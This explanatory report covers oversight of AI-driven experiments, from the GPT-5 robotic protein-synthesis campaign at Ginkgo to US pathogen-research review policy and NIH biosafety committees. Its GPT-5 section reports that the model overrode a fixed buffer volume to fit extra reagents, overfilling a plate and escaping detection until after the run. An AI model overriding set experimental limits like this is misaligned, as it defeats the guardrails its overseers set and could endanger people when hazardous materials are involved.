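# Approval and Independent Replication Requirements for Costly or Hazardous AI-Driven Experiments

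## What AI-driven experiments are and who reviews research now

In an AI-driven experiment, an AI system chooses what to test, directs the work or interprets the result, and people do the rest. Universities, companies and governments already have rules about which research needs permission before it starts and how others should check its findings. Most of those rules were written on the assumption that a person planned the experiment and a committee had time to read the plan.

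OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that the system had tested more than 36,000 biochemical mixtures in search of a cheaper way to make protein.

### What GPT-5 did and what people did

The technique, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without growing living cells. The experimenter breaks open bacteria, keeps their protein-making machinery, and adds DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and energy sources. These ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The test protein fluoresces green, and its brightness gives a quick measure of how much protein the reaction has made.

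*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' own report by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of work over six months. In each round, GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, plus controls. A software check rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, controls or volumes. Robots then mixed the reactions, incubated them (usually for 20 hours) and measured the glow, and software sent the yields back to GPT-5. The model interpreted them, wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses and designed the next plates. The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 recipes designed by GPT-5. The figure of 36,000, on 580 plates, covers the whole project.

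Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people chose the objective and the experimental guardrails and left the design details to GPT-5. Ginkgo staff also wrote every robot protocol, loaded the materials and bought reagents that GPT-5 suggested. When GPT-5's early notebook entries pointed to variation above 40 percent between copies of the same recipe, staff reformulated some stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17 percent.

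The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 reported by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Yield per litre was 27 percent higher. Both figures need some care because they come from reactions the team ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, and they are compared with Jewett's reported numbers instead of a side-by-side test. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the cheapest recipe made 0.29 grams per litre, only slightly more than the 0.25 or so from Jewett's recipe. Another of GPT-5's recipes reached 0.72 grams per litre, with wide variation between replicates.

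It is also hard to say how much of the gain is due to GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, analysis software and Jewett's preprint. Staff had just switched to a new DNA template and a better bacterial extract. Buntz notes that Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had proposed the cheaper nucleotide ingredients central to Jewett's advance before it was given his paper. It is unclear how well the recipes will work for other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on twelve, only six appeared on a standard gel. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), lists among the limitations that the results come from one protein in one cell-free system.

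Two of the 480 plates had errors that the software check missed. On one, a unit error in GPT-5's code left every well with only glucose and ribose. On the other, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for extra reagents, and the reactions overfilled. Smith and colleagues report that they discovered both errors after the run. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what seems to be the overfilled plate, in which GPT-5 specified a negative volume of water and technicians noticed but ran the experiment anyway. The mistake wasted one plate at most, but it would be much more serious with a toxic or reactive material.

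### Self-driving laboratories, cloud laboratories and campaigns

Ginkgo's set-up was both a self-driving laboratory and a cloud laboratory, two terms that people often run together.

A self-driving laboratory joins automated equipment to software that picks the next experiment from the results of the last. Robots alone do not qualify. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) separates robotic laboratories, which repeat predefined operations, from self-driving ones, where each result changes the next experiment. The idea is older than today's language models: King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Eve, a robotic system for early drug discovery from 2015. A well-known current example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which bakes and analyses powders in search of new materials. It runs through the night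 until a rack jams or a sample spills, and then a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (The A-Lab's best-known paper, from 2023, later needed a correction.)

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for customers who order them remotely. The term applies whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. D.J. Kleinbaum of the company Emerald Cloud Lab told a workshop in 2024 that such laboratories still ran human-designed experiments, with technicians working beside the robots (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, 2024). Access has since become cheap, with runs from $39 at a public service that Ginkgo opened on March 2, 2026. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is putting $380 million into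 20 teams to build a national network of remotely accessible, AI-enabled laboratories. Customers don't have to enter the country where the work happens, and the arms-control institute SIPRI (2025) counts cloud laboratories among the new businesses that make export controls against chemical and biological weapons harder to apply.

Work in a self-driving laboratory is usually a campaign, a series of related experiments towards one goal in which each result shapes the next test. GPT-5's six rounds were one campaign. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a smaller one, in which an AI agent looked for the best oxidant for a chemical reaction. A researcher approved the campaign's limits and enabled it. The agent then chose which samples to measure but did not directly control the instrument. Campaigns are awkward for reviewers because nobody can list the experiments at the start.

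### Degrees of autonomy

AI's role in experiments ranges, in several steps, from helping to plan an experiment to running a laboratory that uses each result to choose and carry out the next experiment by itself. King grades these steps by how much people intervene.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs calculations or searches on request | Everything else, from question to conclusion |
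| 1 | Carries out one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates its model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4 | Frames its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
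| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new methods | Stay out of the discovery process |

A chatbot that searches the literature for a chemist is at level 1. GPT-5 worked at level 3 within each round, but staff changed its tools, reagents and DNA template between rounds, which is closer to level 2.

Autonomy scales classify self-driving laboratories differently. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared facilities, treats "self-driving laboratory" as a synonym for full autonomy, its level 5, and gives the A-Lab as the example. King's definitions place self-driving laboratories at level 3 because they work within a set experimental domain. A rule for "level 4 and above" would therefore cover the A-Lab under the first scale but not under King's. The levels also do not measure danger, since a level 3 system might be mixing salts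 or growing a pathogen. King asks developers to report risk separately from autonomy.

### Three decisions

Whether an experiment may run, whether it gets money or machine time, and whether anyone may rely on its result are separate decisions. People often mistake approval of one for approval of the others. A grant panel that scores a proposal highly has judged its promise and has usually left safety to the applicant's institution. A biosafety committee that clears a protocol has judged containment, not scientific value. A journal accepts a paper after the work is over, so its review can't prevent an accident during the experiment.

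In the GPT-5 project, the two companies made all three decisions themselves. Their staff set the limits on what could run, and the main text of their report mentions no biosafety or ethics review. The companies paid for the work and rationed machine time among GPT-5's designs. At first, they had a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, score each design, but the scores had no obvious relation to which designs did well. They then published the result, and a product followed. This doesn't imply that anyone broke a rule. The work used common laboratory strains of *E. coli* and involved no human participants or animals, and much of the US review system doesn't cover privately funded research of that kind.

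### Who decides whether an experiment may run

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which many countries call research ethics committees, review research on human participants. In the United States, a study usually needs IRB review if it involves living people, or their identifiable data or samples, and either has federal funding or falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many universities send all such studies to their board, whoever funds them. Before a study begins, the board checks consent and weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits.

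Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review laboratory work with hazardous or genetically modified biological material. In the US, the review requirement applies mainly to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA at institutions that receive National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for such work. Since July 2026, a separate US policy has covered dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society.

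Local rules can reach further. Boston, where Ginkgo's laboratory stands, regulates laboratories according to what they handle. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and the city requires an annual permit for work with recombinant DNA at level 2 or above and for all laboratories at levels 3 and 4, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. The city's regulations also call for a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the organisation and a public meeting every year, according to Boston University's *Appendix O*. Scientists normally handle common laboratory strains of *E. coli* at level 1, so the GPT-5 work alone may not have needed a permit.

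Animal care committees approve experiments on live animals. Two overlapping sets of rules require this approval in the United States. One covers all vertebrates in research with federal health funding. The other, the Animal Welfare Act, applies regardless of funding but excludes rats and mice bred for research. The committee, which must include a veterinarian, asks whether the study needs animals, how many it needs, and how the researchers will limit pain.

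### Who decides on money and machine time

Funders review research when scientists apply for grants. Outside scientists usually score the proposals, and officials choose among the best. Funders can attach conditions, including proof that an ethics or biosafety committee has approved the work. This review suits campaigns poorly because it happens only once, at the start. In choosing its 20 teams, for example, NSF selected laboratories, and remote users will decide later which experiments to run in them.

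Large shared instruments, such as X-ray sources and telescopes, receive more requests for time than they can grant. An allocation panel of scientists ranks proposals on merit, and facility staff separately check that the work is safe and feasible. A failed experiment can damage costly equipment that other groups are waiting to use, and *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* rejects full autonomy at such sites as an unacceptable operational risk.

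Commercial cloud laboratories have no allocation panel. The customer pays, and the company does its own vetting. Kleinbaum told the National Academies workshop that Emerald checks users and experiments for feasibility, safety and biosecurity. The same company therefore decides whether an experiment may run and whether it gets the machines, and it earns money from the experiments it approves.

### Who decides whether a result can be relied on

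Journal review begins when researchers submit a paper. Editors send it to other specialists, who judge the methods and reasoning from the written account and very rarely repeat the experiment. Researchers can skip this review, at least for a time, by posting a preprint, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did.

Product regulators, such as the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, review a medicine when a company wants to test it on people or sell it. They can inspect the underlying data and demand further trials, which journals cannot do. Scientific American reports that the improved protein-making mixture is already on sale. Because it is a laboratory supply and not a medicine, these regulators do not review it, and its buyers have had to judge the evidence for themselves.

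Two kinds of checking can support these judgements. Reproduction means obtaining the same result again from the original data and code. It catches errors in calculation and analysis. Independent replication means a new experiment by a separate team, with new data, to test whether the finding holds. It can also catch a contaminated reagent, a badly calibrated instrument or plain luck. (Some disciplines use the two words the other way round.)

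For the GPT-5 work, reproduction would mean recalculating the $422 figure from Ginkgo's measurements and price list. Replication would mean another laboratory making its own bacterial extract, mixing the recipe and measuring the yield. The four copies of each recipe on a plate are neither, because they shared the same robots, stock solutions and staff. In the oxidant campaign, a separate analysis of the instrument's signals gave the same ranking as the AI agent's, which is closer to reproduction.

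Cloud laboratories make the distinction between repeating an experiment and independently replicating it slightly less clear. Kleinbaum counts rapid repetition among their strengths because the software records each step exactly. But a second run on the same machines can repeat the same fault, and King asks for results to hold up across different laboratories and implementations.

### Five views on what should change

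People who want to change these arrangements for AI-driven experiments, or to leave them alone, take five broad positions:

- Supporters of independent approval want a body outside the laboratory to clear hazardous experiments before they begin.
- Others would rely on the biosafety committees that institutions already have, with closer scrutiny where the risk is greater.
- Advocates of pre-authorised limits would have reviewers approve the materials, conditions, spending and actions for a whole campaign, and let the AI system choose experiments within them.
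- Those who put replication first want a separate team to confirm important results before anyone uses them.
- Opponents of new rules hold that existing review is enough, and that more of it would delay useful research for little gain in safety or reliability.

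## The case for independent approval before hazardous experiments

People who want an outside body to approve hazardous experiments start by asking who benefits and who is put at risk. The laboratory gets the paper, the patent or the next grant, and the funder gets a return on its money. If a dangerous organism escapes, most of the people who fall ill will have had no say in the experiment and little to gain from it.

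Good intentions don't solve this. Suppose a hypothetical experiment is worth $5 million to the laboratory and its funder, and has one chance in 100,000 of causing an outbreak that costs everyone else $1 trillion. The expected cost to outsiders is $10 million, twice the benefit, so the experiment should not go ahead. A laboratory that counts only its own gains and losses would run it anyway, without lying or breaking a rule.

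The law deals with most dangers by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. A factory that may have to compensate its neighbours has a reason to be careful. But no laboratory could pay for a pandemic, and investigators may never establish where one began, as the continuing dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows. If the threat of paying later is too weak, someone has to decide beforehand whether the experiment should go ahead, and that person shouldn't stand to gain from it. Congress accepted a version of this argument for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted reactors and regulated them.

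Some biologists want the same separation for research on pathogens. Alina Chan, who co-wrote a book on the origin of Covid-19, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have each called for NIH to answer to an independent authority, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that when the government revised its rules in 2024, other researchers proposed an independent agency to decide on experiments that could make microbes deadlier or more contagious.

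Outside reviewers are also biased. They will tend to refuse too much, because people will blame them for an approved experiment that goes wrong, but hardly anyone will blame them for the loss of a vaccine that a refused experiment might have produced. They may also know less than the applicants, since in a small field the best-qualified judges are often collaborators or rivals. These drawbacks are easier to accept where a mistake would be irreversible, so the case for independent approval is strong for work that could start a pandemic and weak for something like GPT-5's mixtures of salts and sugars.

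### How US policy got here

US rules moved towards outside review slowly, often after a scare. In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone ran them or published the results. It left most of that review to scientists on their institutions' existing biosafety committees, and asked for a national board to advise the government. The government created the board but did not yet make the reviews compulsory.

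In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers in the field then voluntarily stopped such work until early 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). In March 2012, a new federal policy covering 15 agents and toxins required funding agencies to check their own projects for "dual-use research of concern", meaning useful work whose results someone could readily use to cause harm. A 2014 policy gave institutions matching duties, and the two policies were meant to work together (Federal Register, 2014). Researchers, their employers and their funders were now all looking for dangerous work, but all three still had a stake in the work going ahead.

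In 2014, the White House stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted that pause in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The HHS review panel was supposed to make approval more independent, but it relied on funding agencies such as NIH to send it cases. It reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). The panel could not tell whether few experiments needed its scrutiny or NIH referred too few, because it saw only what the agencies sent.

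By 2022, the national advisory board wanted to extend review to pathogens that spread easily but kill a small share of patients, such as the Covid-19 virus. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the board was also considering software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. That December, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) called for a policy reset.

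The White House issued new rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described them as broader than the existing rules but narrower than a proposal from the year before. COGR, an association of research institutions, thought they "vastly" expanded the list of agents and experiments that needed review. Reason points out that funding agencies kept the power to decide which experiments got the toughest scrutiny. When Gillum and Vogel brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the rules for two days, participants complained of ambiguous language and too little federal guidance to act on.

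Those rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans. The order also gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took more than 14 months.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

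On July 20, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the government released on July 28. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It binds researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, but only encourages others to follow equivalent procedures.

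The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work counts as DGOF if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
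- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or better at evading detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops a health system from functioning, or heavy losses in farm trade. The seven outcomes closely follow the list in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that they now apply to any biological agent instead of a short list, and that work meeting the definition faces a funding ban instead of extra review. Even some supporters of strict rules find the wording loose. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, thinks agencies could apply it in ways ranging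 "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Research is "potential DGOF" if it *could* lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. Unlike research in the banned category, it can still get federal money after review. Specialists in the field must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

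Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the project) must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and sign an attestation of that decision. A designated official at the institution then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. The institution separately attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator classified it correctly.

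If the work may fall in either category, the investigator takes it to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge the research and no conflict of interest. The government encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and members of their biosafety committee. The committee and the investigator must write an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the application goes in.

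The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is seriously considering and looks for risky work that applicants missed. If it wants to fund a project with DGOF potential, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan describes changes to the experiments, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and early notice to journals.

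These papers go to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The panel should send its recommendation to the agency within 90 days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable", and the agency then makes the decision.

The panel makes sure that a borderline proposal falls outside the banned category of DGOF research, if necessary after changes to the experiments. It cannot approve DGOF research, however good the case for it. The drafting makes this limit less clear. Under a footnote, the benefits of work on medical countermeasures are to be weighed against the possible harm, which seems to make benefits part of the definition of DGOF research. The definition of a risk mitigation plan also rules out using one to allow "potential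 DGOF research", although such research may go ahead under such a plan.

An agency head can request a faster review if the research responds directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security. The panel must aim to finish this review within 30 days. The agency head must consult the White House science office and the national security adviser, and the potential benefits must exceed the risks.

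Review continues after a project is funded. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. Investigators must also keep evaluating their own work, including projects that never went to the panel. If such a project starts to look like potential DGOF, they should stop work, write a risk-benefit analysis and inform the agency. If any project may have become actual DGOF, they must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

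An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The penalty can apply to failing to recognise DGOF research as well as failing to report it. Agencies must also write into each award that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses. A knowingly false attestation could therefore cost a university far more than the grant.

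### When software designs the agent

Suppose a university team applies for a federal grant to use an AI model to design altered versions of a biological agent on a computer. The team does not plan to make any of them.

The policy exempts purely computational work from the ban, even when the software designs new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government treats as a security risk. Exempt projects still involve paperwork, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and every investigator who applies for federal life sciences funding has to make a determination. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) therefore tells its scientists that the policy applies to in silico research as well as laboratory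 work.

Suppose the team adds a second stage, in which robots make and test the most promising designs. If an agent on that list could meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF, the policy applies just as it would if a person had designed it. The investigator has to attest that the agent could meet the definition, the institution's committee has to assess the plan, and the federal panel has to review it before the team receives any money. If the design clearly meets the DGOF definition, the agency cannot fund the second stage.

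There is good reason to restrict making the agent but not designing it on a computer. A design cannot infect anyone, and a ban on computational work would be hard to enforce and would block much harmless research. But a design is easy to copy, and someone not covered by the grant could try to build it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in June 2026 in asking Congress for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would apply when someone orders the DNA to build a design, regardless of who funds the work. For the computational stage, the White House has promised only an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

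The procedure fits this two-stage grant reasonably well because the team can list its designs before making them. In a self-driving laboratory, the later designs do not exist when the investigator signs the attestation, so the investigator would have to attest to everything the software might choose. The policy includes no instructions for doing that, though a team could use its risk mitigation plan to restrict what the software may select.

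If the software then picks something dangerous, the investigator is still responsible. The definition covers work that achieves one of the seven outcomes as well as work that seeks one, so the result counts even if nobody intended it. But the duty to halt depends on someone noticing the danger. In the GPT-5 project, according to the companies, staff discovered the two faulty plates only after the run. With a similar delay, the robots would already have made a hazardous agent before anyone had a reason to stop.

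The 90-day target is also long for this kind of work. GPT-5's six rounds took six months, so a single 90-day review would have lengthened the project by half, and a separate review for each round could have added about a year and a half. The policy avoids these repeated delays by requiring one review per project and another only if the risk rises.

### What is in place so far

The policy set its deadlines from the date of issue, July 20, 2026. By late November, two of them had passed.

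| Deadline | What should be ready | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | The federal review body | No sign of it in Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes |
| November 17, 2026 | Agency guidance for institutions, and the list of entities of concern | Institutions still waiting for NIH's guidance |
| January 16, 2027 | Institutional review entities, contact officials and staff training, and new terms in federal awards | Not yet due |

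The deadline for agency guidance is uncertain because one section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it, while the introduction gives them 180, which would move the deadline to January 16. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, both use 120 days.

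Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its "watchlist" in late November and told institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. The entry does not mention the review body. The list already included an NIH notice from November 16 and another from November 13 with detailed guidance on buying synthetic DNA. University web pages can lag behind events, but it would be odd for the editors to include those notices and miss the guidance on DGOF.

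Universities have begun to prepare anyway. At the University of Michigan, researchers answer biosafety questions on the form they complete for every proposal, whether or not the money is federal. According to the university's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*, some answers automatically open a self-assessment for dangerous gain-of-function research, and biosafety committee staff then read the completed assessment.

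The delay matters most to researchers whose work has already stopped. NIH will lift the 2025 suspension only when both the guidance and the review panel exist. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The panel might quickly clear some of this work, but the teams cannot apply until it exists, so the approval requirement has the same effect on them as a ban.

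### How independent is the review?

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) promised "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that might make biological agents more harmful. The new panel is more distant from the research than the earlier arrangements were. It serves every agency, so no single agency can shape it around its own grants. The panel must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations.

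But the funding agencies set up the panel. Its members will include "officials" as well as outside experts, and the policy does not bar officials from the agencies whose grants the panel reviews. The policy also does not define "conflict of interest", so it is unclear whether a scientist with a grant from the agency in question would count as conflicted. The panel will write its own charter, which could settle these points.

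The panel's advice is also only a recommendation, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes. An agency does not have to follow it or explain publicly why it hasn't. Still, an agency may find it hard to fund a project that the panel has found to be DGOF, because it would have to argue that the panel misread the definition, and it must report each year to the White House on the projects the panel reviewed. It could more easily turn down a project that the panel had cleared.

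The weakest point is how cases reach the panel. The process starts with an investigator who wants the grant, although Bhattacharya calls it "top-down". The institution, which also benefits from the grant, checks the investigator's answer, and then the agency that wants to fund the work checks it again. Independent approval is meant to avoid relying on the judgement of these same people. The panel can audit negative attestations at random, but the policy caps audits at 25 percent a year and sets no minimum, so auditing none would comply. The penalties do give institutions a reason to flag doubtful work, and a nervous university may refer too much rather than too little.

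The fast route has a similar flaw. The agency head who wants the research requests the quick review, and must already believe that the benefits exceed the risks. An independent reviewer would mainly want to judge whether they do.

A 2025 episode shows how much the initial sorting of projects matters. NIH's leadership asked its infectious disease institute to identify projects that could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Staff drew up a list, then shortened it based on their own judgment of which projects qualified. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

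Supporters of outside approval can fairly cite this as a case of insiders narrowing the rules for projects in their own portfolio. But the staff knew the science, and Huxiu notes that critics see little pandemic danger in tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Outsiders can't easily tell whose list was better. Memoli was no more independent than the staff he overruled, since he worked for the same agency and was carrying out a presidential order. The new panel will have more expertise than Memoli, but it too will work close to the White House, which must approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

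Reason argues that oversight truly separate from the funding agencies would need an act of Congress. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board that could refuse federal money for high-risk projects. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill and says it is awaiting action by the full Senate.

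Such a board would fix the problem that agencies can ignore the panel's advice. It would have less effect on which cases get reviewed, because under the bill the head of the funding agency would still notify the board of work found to be high-risk. To find other cases, the board would need the staff and the legal power to inspect proposals that nobody had flagged.

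## The case for relying on biosafety committees, with scrutiny scaled to risk

A single federal panel can look closely at only a few projects. Most laboratory work with biological hazards is far less dangerous than the research that the July 2026 gain-of-function policy targets, and in the United States much of it already goes to an institutional biosafety committee. In March, ABSA International (2026), a professional association for biosafety staff, asked NIH to let these committees oversee more kinds of hazard and to release well-understood, low-risk work from full review, which would leave members more time for experiments that could hurt someone.

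Biosafety committees are close enough to inspect the laboratories they oversee. The same experiment may be safe in one laboratory and risky in another, depending on the ventilation, the condition of the equipment and who is on duty at night. A national reviewer who reads a proposal for a robotic laboratory learns that the robots work inside a sealed cabinet, but a member of the university's own committee can inspect the cabinet and ask what happens when a robot arm drops a plate overnight.

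### How the committees began and how they work

In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. In 1976, NIH issued Guidelines based on this idea and gave local committees a part in applying them.

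To start a project, an investigator sends the committee a description of the organism, the genetic changes, the procedures and the laboratory. Members decide whether the containment and training are adequate, and can ask for changes or refuse approval. A committee needs at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). Most of the others are typically scientists who serve alongside doing their own research. A biosafety officer, usually one of the institution's safety staff, inspects laboratories and advises the committee.

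The Guidelines still cover experiments based on the technique used rather than the danger. They can cover putting the gene for a fluorescent protein into harmless bacteria but leave out growing an unmodified pathogen. Many institutions have filled part of this gap voluntarily. In a national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, most respondents said their committee reviewed biological hazards beyond those NIH required.

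### What the draft NIH policy would change

On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines with a policy based on hazard. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the full draft, which would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). Unlike the Guidelines, the new policy would not cover genetically modified plants.

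The draft applies to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project, so such a university could not avoid review by building its robotic laboratory with a private gift. A company with no NIH funding could ignore the policy, although NIH encourages everyone to follow it. ABSA International wants one framework for assessing biological risk regardless of funding, but NIH has no general power to regulate laboratories it doesn't fund.

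The draft divides oversight among the federal government, the institution and the investigator. Investigators make the first risk assessment and choose the containment, but they cannot approve their own work. The approver depends largely on the microbe's risk group, which runs from 1 (unlikely to make a healthy adult ill) to 4 (serious disease, often with no treatment).

| Who must approve before work starts | Main examples |
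|---|---|
| NIH and the committee | New or animal-borne agents with no established risk group or containment level; first requests to handle group 3 or 4 agents at lower containment |
| The full committee | Unmodified group 3 or 4 agents; prions and the most tightly controlled toxins; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms that are not in the row below |
| One or more members acting for the committee | Unmodified group 2 agents; genetically modified group 1 agents; well-characterised cell lines; low-risk genes carried by plasmids or certain disabled viruses; minor amendments |

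Even where NIH must approve the work, the local committee can demand further precautions because it knows the building and the staff.

Delegated review, in the last row, would bring the most relief. The present Guidelines do not permit it, according to a comparison of the two sets of rules by NIH (2026). Participants at a meeting summarised by NIH (2026) had asked for it so that a biosafety officer or a few committee members could approve lower-risk experiments. Under the draft, those reviewers can refer doubtful cases to the full committee and must report every approval at its next meeting.

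ABSA International would go further and let institutions only register some of the safest work. The draft may instead increase oversight of such work, because it has no list of exempt experiments and puts genetically modified group 1 microbes in the delegated tier. Some routine cloning that is exempt today could therefore need a reviewer's approval, unless the institution decides that the work poses no potential risk to health and so falls outside the policy.

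Some safety staff would welcome that. One respondent to ABSA International's member surveys wrote that researchers already resist basic precautions in the lowest-risk laboratories unless staff can cite the NIH Guidelines. Ten other people "liked" the comment, one of the highest counts in the published responses. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a real drawback of exemption, which is that safety officers lose their main reason to visit.

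NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for publication in autumn 2026. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy still appeared to be a draft in early December. It would take effect six months after publication, so the Guidelines should remain in force well into 2027.

### A robotic cell-culture campaign

Suppose a university's robotic laboratory grows a well-studied human cell line to make a protein. An AI system will choose the nutrients, the temperature and which of 20 plasmids (small rings of DNA) to put into the cells. All 20 carry low-risk genes. Under the draft, one committee member could approve this campaign on the committee's behalf.

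The investigator would tell that reviewer about the cells, the plasmids, the steps the robots carry out, the containment, the emergency plan and the staff training. The draft doesn't specifically require the investigator to mention that software will choose the experiments, though a careful reviewer might ask. AI appears only in the draft's definition of a "novel" agent or organism, which gives the example of organisms made by synthetic biology together with AI.

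Approval lasts up to three years. During that time, the laboratory needs approval before making any change that might affect the original safety assessment. A new nutrient mix would not normally require it. If the software called for a twenty-first plasmid with another harmless gene, the investigator could probably submit a minor amendment to the same reviewer. If it called for a virus that inserts genes permanently into the cells' DNA, the change would fall outside the delegated tier and need the full committee's approval.

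The software could also raise the risk without choosing any new biological material. It might move the cells from tiny wells to a large tank, or add a mixing step that throws droplets into the air. The draft lists large volumes and aerosols among the factors reviewers must consider, so either change should go back to them. If the system designed a new disease-causing virus with no established risk group, NIH would also have to approve the work, and the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research might apply.

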